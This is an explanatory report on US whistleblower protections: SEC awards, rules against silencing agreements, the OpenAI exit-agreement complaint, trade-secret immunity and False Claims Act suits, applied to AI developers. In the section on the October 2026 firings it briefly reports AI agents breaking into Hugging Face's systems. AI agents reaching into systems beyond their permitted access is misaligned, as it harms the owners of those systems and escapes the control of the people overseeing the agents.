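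Two people inflate the count of tips. They sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose from roughly 10,000 to 15,000.

Critics see the drop in awards as deliberate policy. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC refused all 24 claims in the last three months of 2025. Jacobin's *Trump’s SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), a hostile account from a left-wing magazine, connects those refusals with the views of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who has argued that the program creates "perverse incentives". Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that small awards and refusals on technical grounds will put off senior executives, who often know the most and have the most to lose.

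The other explanation for the fall is timing. Sean McKessy, who first ran the SEC's whistleblower office and now represents whistleblowers, saw "reason for cautious optimism" in the 2025 figures, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Staff had recommended 82 awards that year, more than the number of people the SEC paid, so at least some were still to come. Outten & Golden (2026), another law firm, contrasts the fall with the SEC's own estimate that it would probably owe about $218 million to $655 million in further awards.

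A few large awards can change the yearly totals a great deal. The $279 million award made up nearly half of the money awarded in 2023. In 2026 the SEC awarded nothing in the first quarter, then made an award of more than $50 million in April for a tip about misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). By August 10 it had awarded $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people. It awarded about $70 million more in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year, so neither the January total nor the August total was a good guide to the full year.

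Timing doesn't fully explain the drop in awards, however. Without the record award, the 2023 total would still have been about $320 million, twice the total for 2026 and five times that for 2025. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thinks the SEC has become "more stingy" even though it still supports the program. The smaller awards may yet discourage people from reporting. Tips have risen, but people who reported in 2025 may have had the 2023 payments in mind. Tips have also become easier to write, and whistleblowers' lawyers told Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, that artificial intelligence is producing a surge of them.

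The drop in sanctions may matter more in the long run. The SEC (2026) reported obtaining orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. Even if every case had come from a whistleblower and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the 30% maximum would total only about $330 million. Awards usually follow sanctions by a year or more, so most of the decline has probably not affected whistleblowers yet.

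The mix of cases has also changed. Public companies and their subsidiaries accounted for less than 7% of the 235 stand-alone actions in 2026, or about 16 cases, according to a count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research cited by Legal 500. An engineer with evidence against a large listed manufacturer has to hope that her tip leads to one of these few cases.

### Retaliation and *Digital Realty*

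Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, but the Supreme Court has limited who can use that right. Paul Somers was a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, a listed property company. He told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC anything. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Court unanimously held that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

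The SEC had interpreted the law to cover people who reported only inside the company. The Court ruled that the law's definition of a whistleblower excluded them. Congress had written Dodd-Frank to get information to the SEC, and Somers had not given the SEC any.

Dodd-Frank gives workers stronger remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley. It allows them to go straight to federal court, usually within six years, and to collect double back pay. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report internally at listed companies, but they must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and they recover only the pay they lost.

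Suppose the battery engineer emails her manager about the failed tests on Monday, and the company dismisses her on Tuesday. She has only Sarbanes-Oxley to rely on. If she had sent the same results to the SEC on Sunday, she could probably have used both laws. The award rules encourage her to report internally, since this can raise her percentage, yet the retaliation rules make it safer to tell the SEC first. A careful lawyer would probably tell her to do both on the same day. (A separate SEC rule forbids her employer to stop her by contract.)

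### When a hidden danger becomes securities fraud

Companies may not lie to investors about anything important or mislead them with half-truths. But they have no general duty to tell investors everything they know, including what they know about dangers.

The Supreme Court applied both principles in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which brought in about 70% of its revenue. Doctors and patients had reported that some users lost their sense of smell. Matrixx still told investors to expect strong growth, and it called the idea that Zicam caused the problem unfounded. When shareholders sued, Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, so investors did not need to know about them.

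The Court unanimously rejected that argument. Regulators and doctors act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, and a reasonable investor may too, especially when most of a company's sales depend on one product. The ruling let the shareholders' suit go ahead, but it did not decide whether Matrixx had committed fraud. The Court also stressed that the law does not require companies to disclose every important fact, only those needed to keep their other statements from misleading.

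The battery company therefore committed a clear violation if it knew about the failed tests when it said its cells had passed every one. If it had said only that it cared deeply about quality, a court would probably find the remark too vague to mislead anyone. If it had said nothing about fire, the engineer would have a weak case to take to the SEC, however dangerous the batteries were. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders cannot sue over pure silence under the part of the anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements.

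The Boeing case shows that a safety problem can lead to SEC charges. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle charges over the 737 MAX. Neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. A month after the first crash, Boeing had assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the flight-control system MCAS posed a safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. After the second crash, Muilenburg said that there had been no gaps in the certification process, although the SEC found that he had information to the contrary.

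The SEC compared what Boeing had said with what Boeing's own records showed. Lawyers could do this without working out how long a pilot takes to react to a false alarm. If an insider's tip had led to the case, the award could have been between about $20 million and $60 million.

But the charges concerned what Boeing said after the first crash had killed 189 people. A Boeing employee who sent the SEC the ten-second simulator result in 2012 would have needed to identify a statement to investors that the result made misleading. The SEC might have passed the information to the FAA, but it would have had no obvious case of its own.

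The SEC's powers fit drug companies more closely, because their investors want to know what the drug regulator thinks. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) describes a settlement that year with the former chief executive and former finance chief of a biopharmaceutical company over misleading statements about the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) feedback on its main drug candidate. The two agencies also agreed that year to coordinate more closely on what life-sciences companies disclose. This could help move a whistleblower's evidence from the SEC, which pays for it, to the FDA, which can act on the product.

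### Private companies and AI developers

The rules against securities fraud apply to any sale of securities, including shares that an unlisted start-up sells to a venture fund or a wealthy individual.

Theranos, a private company that claimed to run hundreds of blood tests from a few drops of blood, raised more than $700 million before its collapse. In March 2018 the SEC charged it with fraud for deceiving investors about its technology, which could do only a small number of the tests. The false claims also put patients at risk of wrong results. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients, although both groups had heard much the same claims. Holmes's settlement with the SEC included a $500,000 penalty, half the $1 million threshold for an award, and the company had little money left to collect.

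Many AI developers also raise money privately, so the same rules apply to what they tell investors. Suppose an AI company sends prospective investors a document saying that its model gave no useful help with biological weapons in internal tests, when its own researchers had found that it did. The researchers' result is a risk finding, meaning a result, incident or internal judgment that an AI system may cause serious harm. An employee who sent the SEC both the finding and the document would be reporting a possible securities violation, and could earn an award if the sanctions exceeded $1 million.

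She would have to show that the finding mattered to investors. It might, since a dangerous model could bring lawsuits, new regulation or a delayed release. But some investors could see a model that is alarmingly good at breaking into computers as a valuable product. The company could also show the finding to its investors in confidence, in which case it would not have deceived them, even if the government and the public knew nothing.

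Private companies also make fewer statements that an employee could prove false. Listed companies must file regular reports on the main risks to their business, and a whistleblower can compare these with the internal evidence. Private companies generally file no such reports, and they tend to make their claims to investors in confidential presentations that the researchers who run safety tests may never see.

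The SEC has shown more interest in companies that exaggerate their AI than in those that hide its dangers. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had made false claims about using AI. They paid a combined $400,000, well short of the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award. The agency says it is still concentrating on disclosures about AI, according to National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). Overstating what a model can do and understating its danger both mislead investors, so the law could reach either. Understated danger is harder to detect from outside, whereas customers soon notice when a product doesn't work.

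*Digital Realty* hurts employees of private companies most. A researcher at a private AI developer usually cannot rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, as the battery engineer could. If the company fires her after she tells only her manager that it has misled its investors, neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank is likely to help her. Dodd-Frank protects her once she has told the SEC.

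## The ban on silencing agreements and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI

A researcher who wants to tell the SEC that her company has misled investors may have signed a contract that seems to forbid it. Confidentiality agreements are routine at technology companies, and most of what they protect, such as designs and customer lists, doesn't interest regulators. But some also work as silencing agreements. The SEC has banned these since 2011 where they impede reports to the SEC itself. In 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused the company of breaking that ban.

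### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

Under SEC Rule 21F-17(a), nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. That includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, unless the agreement protects what clients tell their lawyers (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Under the rule's second paragraph, if an employee has approached SEC staff, the staff may talk to that employee without first asking the company's lawyers.

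The SEC reads "any action" to include asking someone to sign the clause. An employee who reads that she needs permission to talk to outsiders would have to hire a lawyer to find out whether the company would sue her. If she decides to say nothing, the company has nothing to enforce, so the clause silences her without leaving any record of enforcement, and the SEC never learns that she had something to report.

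The SEC also objects to clauses that allow an employee to report but make her give up any award for it. Suppose an engineer could expect $3 million from the SEC if her tip succeeded, and her employer offers her $50,000 in severance pay to waive the award. If she signs, she may still send the tip, but she would run the same risks with no chance of an award.

### From KBR to Foot Locker

KBR, an engineering company in Houston, was the first to pay a penalty over such wording. Witnesses in some of its internal investigations had to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from contacting it, but it saw a "potential chilling effect" in the wording, and KBR paid $130,000. The company added a sentence telling employees that they could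 report to the SEC and other federal agencies without permission. It also had to notify everyone who had signed the statement since August 2011 that they could do so, according to National Law Review.

In 2016 the SEC found that a severance agreement had kept at least one former employee of NeuStar, a technology company, from talking to the agency. Under the agreement, departing employees would lose nearly all of their severance pay if they disparaged the company to anyone, including regulators. NeuStar paid $180,000 over the violation.

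Monolith Resources was an unlisted clean-technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees, according to *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Its separation agreements let former employees take part in government investigations but not collect any money for doing so. The SEC fined it $225,000 in September 2023, as National Law Review's *SEC Levies Six Figure Fine Against Private Company* reports. The fine matters for private AI developers because it shows that the SEC applies the rule to unlisted companies too.

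The rule also protects customers. From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked retail clients to sign a confidentiality agreement when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreement let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative, which matters because the SEC can't question people it doesn't know about. Hundreds of clients signed, and the firm paid $18 million, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

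In September 2024 seven listed companies settled with the SEC on the same day for a combined $3 million, an average of about $430,000 each. All seven had used agreements that made people waive whistleblower awards. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* notes that the SEC charged the companies even though the agreements expressly allowed people to file a charge with a government agency. One of the seven, the credit bureau TransUnion, told Insurance Journal that it was changing its agreements voluntarily (*SEC Hits 7 Companies With Penalties for Violating Whistleblower Protections*, 2024).

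Some lawyers think the SEC has stretched its own rule. Andrew Ceresney announced the KBR case as the SEC's head of enforcement. Nine years later, as a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, he co-wrote an account of how broadly the agency now applies the rule (Ceresney, June and Riewe, in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC’s Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*). Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, questions whether the rule's phrase "no person" covers everyone. Courts have had few chances to decide, because companies nearly always settle these cases. A judge might well agree that a ban on contacting the SEC impedes people even if nobody enforces it. The argument that award waivers also impede people is less certain, because an employee who signs one remains free to report.

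The SEC has brought few of these cases since 2025. In May 2026 it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) calls this the first such action under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025. About 148 departing employees, including senior executives and staff in finance and legal jobs, had waived their right to whistleblower awards in return for severance pay. The SEC found a violation, although its order, *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), states that the agency knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the clause and that the company had begun to remove it before the SEC got in touch.

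The penalty was $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). That is a small amount for a large company and well below the $1 million in sanctions required for a whistleblower award. Someone who reports a clause like Foot Locker's to the SEC will therefore normally get nothing unless the tip leads to larger sanctions.

Two investment advisers in the hedge fund group Two Sigma settled a much larger case, for $90 million, in January 2025, before Atkins arrived. The case was mainly about weaknesses in their trading models that they had known of and failed to fix. The separation agreements were a secondary charge, although a summary of the SEC's 2025 annual report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, attributes the $90 million to them. Staffing as well as policy may help explain the gap before Foot Locker. Covington's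 *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025) counts fewer stand-alone enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 than in any of the previous ten years, and reports that the agency had lost about a fifth of its workforce.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives, and even from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. At a fast-growing start-up, this stake can be worth far more than an employee's salary.

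Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He had resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He expected to lose his equity, which he valued at about $1.7 million and said was around 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

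OpenAI's threat was harsher than anything in the Foot Locker agreements, because Foot Locker paid people extra if they signed, whereas OpenAI proposed to take back something its own people had already earned. Kokotajlo alone stood to lose more than eleven times the penalty Foot Locker later paid.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within a day or so. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promises not to disparage the company, except where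 the promise was mutual, and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

On June 4, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven, including Kokotajlo, came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, but asked them not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

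The signatories also pointed out that people who report risks that are not yet illegal lack protection, and that changing exit agreements could not fix this.

### The complaint to the SEC

The public learned of the complaint through Congress. On July 1, 2024, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, about a formal complaint they had recently filed. Whistleblowers gave a copy of the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, and the Washington Post reported on it on July 13. The complaint itself remains confidential, so public knowledge of the case comes from the letter and the whistleblowers' lawyers.

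The letter alleges four violations, listed in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). Each resembles conduct the SEC has penalised elsewhere.

| What the letter alleges | Why it might impede a report | Closest SEC case |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on disparaging OpenAI had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC | A tip accusing the company of fraud is also a disparaging statement | NeuStar |
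| Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The company learns who wants to report, and can refuse | KBR |
| Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential | The SEC can't easily find an illegal clause that nobody may show it | J.P. Morgan Securities, whose clients had to keep their settlements secret |
| Employees had to waive payments that Congress meant for whistleblowers | Reporting carries the same risk and brings no reward | Monolith, Foot Locker |

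The SEC has published no finding on any of these allegations. If OpenAI's contracts did contain the terms the letter describes, the agency's earlier orders suggest that the company broke the rule, even if it never enforced them. Its policy change in May would not have erased the violation, since Foot Locker paid a penalty even though it had dropped its clause before the SEC contacted it. Much would depend on the exact wording. A sentence elsewhere in the contract that allowed reports to government agencies would weaken the first two allegations but probably not the fourth.

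The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company tell all past and current employees of their right to report, and to penalise it for every improper agreement. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, 500 agreements would cost OpenAI $500,000, so for a company of its size the notices to employees might have mattered more than the money.

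Their lawyers also relied on other laws. In *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, Luskin (2024), who worked for the firm, cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a federal trade-secrets law as well as Rule 21F-17. The Sarbanes-Oxley argument looks weaker because OpenAI was not a listed company.

### Replies, and the SEC's silence

OpenAI did not accept that it had broken the law. A spokeswoman told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on disparagement from its exit process. Later in 2024 the company published its policy on raising concerns.

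Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's staff twice in July and requested records. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and, if so, to request copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since then. He asked for answers by August 15.

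The question about permission was the most useful one. Even a few requests would have shown that employees took the consent clause seriously, and OpenAI's replies would have shown how it used that power. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask. OpenAI's answers, if it gave any, do not appear to be public. (Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers the following year.)

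By the end of October 2026, the SEC had announced neither charges against OpenAI over the agreements nor a decision to drop the matter. The agency seldom confirms that it is investigating anyone and can close a case without saying so, so its silence is not evidence that the contracts were legal. The press and OpenAI's own staff got the company to withdraw its threat to vested equity in about a week, before the lawyers wrote to Gensler. More than two years after that letter, nobody outside the SEC can say whether it has had any effect at the agency.

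### A lawful but dangerous model

Suppose an engineer at a private AI developer finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. No law forbids the model, and the company has told its investors nothing false. She wants to warn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Her contract bars her from sharing confidential information with any outsider without the company's consent.

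Rule 21F-17 does not protect that conversation, because the Commerce Department is not the SEC and the danger is not a possible securities violation. The SEC could still act against the contract, since the same words would stop her from reporting fraud to the SEC. Whether that helped her would depend on how the company rewrote the clause. KBR told its employees they could go to any federal agency, but a company could satisfy the rule by exempting only reports to the SEC, which would not help the engineer.

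She also cannot enforce the rule herself, because only the SEC can. If the company sued her for breach of contract, she could ask the court not to enforce the agreement on grounds of public policy, as courts often do when a contract would hide a crime. That argument is weaker when the contract hides something legal.

According to Luskin, Kohn thinks the safest way to report a concern about AI safety is to file an anonymous complaint with the SEC or the CFTC, the derivatives regulator. His advice makes sense for an engineer who can tie the danger to something the company told investors. But she would be reporting a danger such as a virus to an agency of lawyers and accountants, and would have to hope they passed the complaint to someone who understood it.

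### Trade secrets

A company can also sue an employee for revealing a trade secret, which is information the company has tried to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. An AI developer's training methods could easily qualify. Congress created an exception for whistleblowers, now section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

An employee is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also disclose the secret in a court filing made under seal, including in her own retaliation suit.

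This is in one way broader than the SEC's rule, because it covers officials at every level of government and suspected violations of any law. An engineer who believed her company had broken an environmental law could therefore show the EPA a secret process. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, researchers or campaign groups.

The immunity also doesn't cover the engineer with the virus result, because she is telling a government official but doesn't suspect a violation of law. She could try to describe the danger without revealing how the model works, which would reduce the risk of a trade-secret claim. The company might still sue her for breach of contract, because the result itself is confidential.

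An employee who reports a suspected crime may still have to defend a lawsuit. The insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, after he took boxes of documents from its offices. Loftus said he had given them to his lawyer in order to report wrongdoing. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

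The act also requires employers to mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or to refer in the contract to a policy that mentions it. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the federal act. The immunity doesn't cover unlawful access to files, so someone who obtains a document that way can be liable for the access even if she takes the document straight to the authorities.

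### The firings of October 2026

In another dispute about outside disclosures, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, and found that some had set their messages to him to disappear.

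OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for AI whistleblowers. Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for one of the groups that investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

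Neither side's account can be checked without knowing what, if anything, the researchers passed on. But under the laws described here, who received the information matters more than what it was. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, as saying that California law protects reports to the government or inside the company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and he doubts there should be one. Rule 21F-17 would not help the three researchers either, unless OpenAI had also tried to stop them from communicating with the SEC.

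Companies have reasons to guard their designs. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed that autumn to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It still told its employees not to share model architectures with them, because of the risk of leaks. But the fired researchers had warned inside OpenAI about new architectures that could make models harder to understand or control. An employee may find it hard to report that kind of risk without also revealing a trade secret.

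Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman on October 29 to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. In their letter, the lawmakers also write that two employees warned executives internally, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Citing the New York Times, they write that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Casar had written to OpenAI before, and the lawmakers say its August 31 reply did not mention the two employees' warnings.

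## Private suits for the government under the False Claims Act

The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's contracts had to wait for the SEC to act. A relator, who sues in the government's name under the False Claims Act, can usually continue the suit even if the Justice Department declines to join it.

The act concerns money, so it applies to a company that hides a danger only if the company has billed the government or drawn a federal grant on false terms. AI developers now sell a lot to the government. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and it reached agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. A supplier that lied about what it was selling could face one of these suits.

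### A suit from filing to payment

Suppose the company with the failed fire tests also sells batteries to the Army under a contract that requires every cell to pass. It ships cells that failed and sends 100 invoices for $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The engineer who has the test results decides to sue.

The engineer needs a lawyer, because courts generally don't let relators represent themselves in what is really the government's case. The lawyer files the complaint under seal, without the company's knowledge, and gives the Justice Department a copy and a written account of her evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, according to the appeals-court ruling in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (Branch, 2026). Judges often extend the seal for years while government lawyers collect documents and question witnesses. The engineer must keep the suit secret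 during that time, but she can still tell a safety agency about the batteries.

The Justice Department then decides whether to intervene and take primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the engineer can proceed alone, though the department can still join later for good cause. Once it has joined, it can dismiss the suit over her objection. The Supreme Court held in *Polansky* (2023) that judges should allow such dismissals in "all but the most exceptional cases".

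If the engineer wins, the company owes three times what the government lost. If the failed cells were worthless to the Army, that is

3 × $10 million = $30 million.

If the government joined the suit, she receives 15% to 25% of the recovery, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. If it did not, she receives 25% to 30%, or $7.5 million to $9 million, to compensate her for the cost and risk of suing without the government's help. The Justice Department has historically joined fewer than a quarter of these suits, and most of the others recover nothing.

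The company also owes a penalty for each false claim, which the Justice Department set at $14,308 to $28,619 in 2025. Penalties on 100 invoices would add roughly $1.4 million to $2.9 million, and the engineer would receive a share of that. Most successful cases settle, often for about double the loss. If the battery company paid $20 million to settle a case that the government had joined, she would receive $3 million to $5 million.

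A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for her part in it gets nothing.

### Knowledge and materiality

The company must have submitted the false claim knowingly, which covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness don't count, but the relator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to defraud the government. A supplier that suspects its batteries are dangerous and cancels the fire tests to avoid finding out could be liable. This partly answers Wagner's worry about firms that choose not to study the harm they cause, though only where the firm has promised the government something about the result.

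The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The leading case began with the death in 2009 of Yarushka Rivera, a teenage patient at a mental-health clinic in Massachusetts. Her mother and stepfather learned that only one of the five people who had treated her there was properly licensed. The supposed psychiatrist who had prescribed her medication was a nurse who was not allowed to prescribe without supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, using codes for specific types of therapy and professional.

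In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a clinic's bills for treatment by unlicensed staff could be false even though none of them stated that the staff had licences. Anyone who read the billing codes would assume that qualified people had provided the treatment, so the clinic had told a half-truth. The Court did not decide whether a request for payment without such detail also implies that the company has followed the rules.

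A company that sells the government guns it knows don't shoot can't defend itself by pointing out that the contract never said they had to. But the Court called the materiality standard "demanding". If the government buys health services and requires the provider to use American-made staplers, using a foreign stapler doesn't make every medical bill fraudulent. A requirement isn't material just because the contract calls it a condition of payment, or because officials could have refused to pay. Officials' past behaviour is better evidence. A rule is probably material if they regularly refuse to pay suppliers who break it, and probably isn't if they know about the breach and pay in full.

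The battery engineer has a strong case on this point, because the contract names the fire test and battery fires clearly matter to the Army. Her case would be much weaker if an Army official had seen the failed results and approved the invoices anyway.

### Who can bring the suit

Under the first-to-file bar, the engineer can't bring a related suit, even with good evidence, while a colleague's earlier suit over the same facts is pending. She may not know about his suit, because it is under seal. Branch notes that if a court dismisses his suit on procedural grounds, it no longer blocks hers.

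Under the public-disclosure bar, a court must dismiss the suit if the news media, a congressional report or certain federal proceedings have already revealed substantially the same allegations, unless the government objects or the relator is an "original source". The engineer would qualify as one if she had told the government what she knew before a news story revealed the allegations. After the story came out, she could still qualify if she had independent knowledge that materially added to it and shared that knowledge with the government before suing.

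Congress wrote the public disclosure bar so that the government would pay people who bring it new information, not people who copy complaints from newspapers. The order of events therefore matters for AI employees. Several of them have taken their concerns to the press or published open letters, and a detailed article about a company's broken security promises could block a later suit by a colleague who has little to add to it.

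### The record year

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. That is about a third more than the previous record of 980, set a year earlier. More than $5.3 billion of the year's settlements and judgments came from relators' suits, including ones filed in earlier years. The total of over $6.8 billion beat the 2014 record of $6.1 billion, although relators received less money, according to National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

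The government hasn't collected all of this money. According to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026), the total includes $1.6 billion from a case against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, which has appealed. Without that case, the year's total would be about $5.2 billion, not a record. Two former sales representatives brought the case over the marketing of HIV drugs and won at trial without the government. The jury put the loss at $120 million. Trebling raised that to $360 million, and penalties on nearly 160,000 claims added about $1.28 billion.

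Health care accounts for more than $5.7 billion of the total, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That leaves roughly $1.1 billion for everything else, including weapons, software and unpaid customs duties. Doctors and drug companies send public insurers millions of bills, and lawyers have decades of experience working out which are false. They have much less experience with software and almost none with AI models.

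### The constitutional challenge

The private suits may not survive in their present form. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019. She alleged that they gave Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, false diagnosis codes to collect more money. The government declined to join. After several years of litigation, the companies argued that the Constitution did not allow her to bring the case, and in September 2024 a federal trial judge agreed.

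The judge reasoned that a relator exercises significant government power, much as a special prosecutor does, and holds a continuing "office of relator". The Constitution requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, and nobody had appointed Zafirov. Early Congresses had passed similar laws, but this did not persuade the judge.

On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision. Writing for the court, Branch compared relators to a surgeon who examined applicants for military pensions. The Supreme Court had held in 1879 that the surgeon was not an officer, because he worked only when an applicant turned up and earned a fee for each examination. A relator's role likewise ends with her case, and she gets a single payment if she wins. If she drops out, nobody takes her place, whereas a successor took over the same investigation when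 an independent counsel resigned.

This was the easier of the constitutional questions. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant power, and it sent two other arguments back to the trial judge. The companies say the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, and he can't ensure that the laws are faithfully executed if he has too little control over the people enforcing them. A relator has no public duties and may stand to gain millions, yet she decides whether to accuse someone on the government's behalf. Ordinary prosecutors, by contrast, can drop a weak or unfair case without losing money.

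Defenders of the suits reply that Congress has allowed them since the first years of the republic, when many of the Constitution's framers were still in office. They also point out that the fraud claim belongs to the government, which can give part of it to a private person, and that the Justice Department can take over the suit or end it. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that a relator may sue as a part-owner of the government's claim, but it expressly did not decide the question of presidential power.

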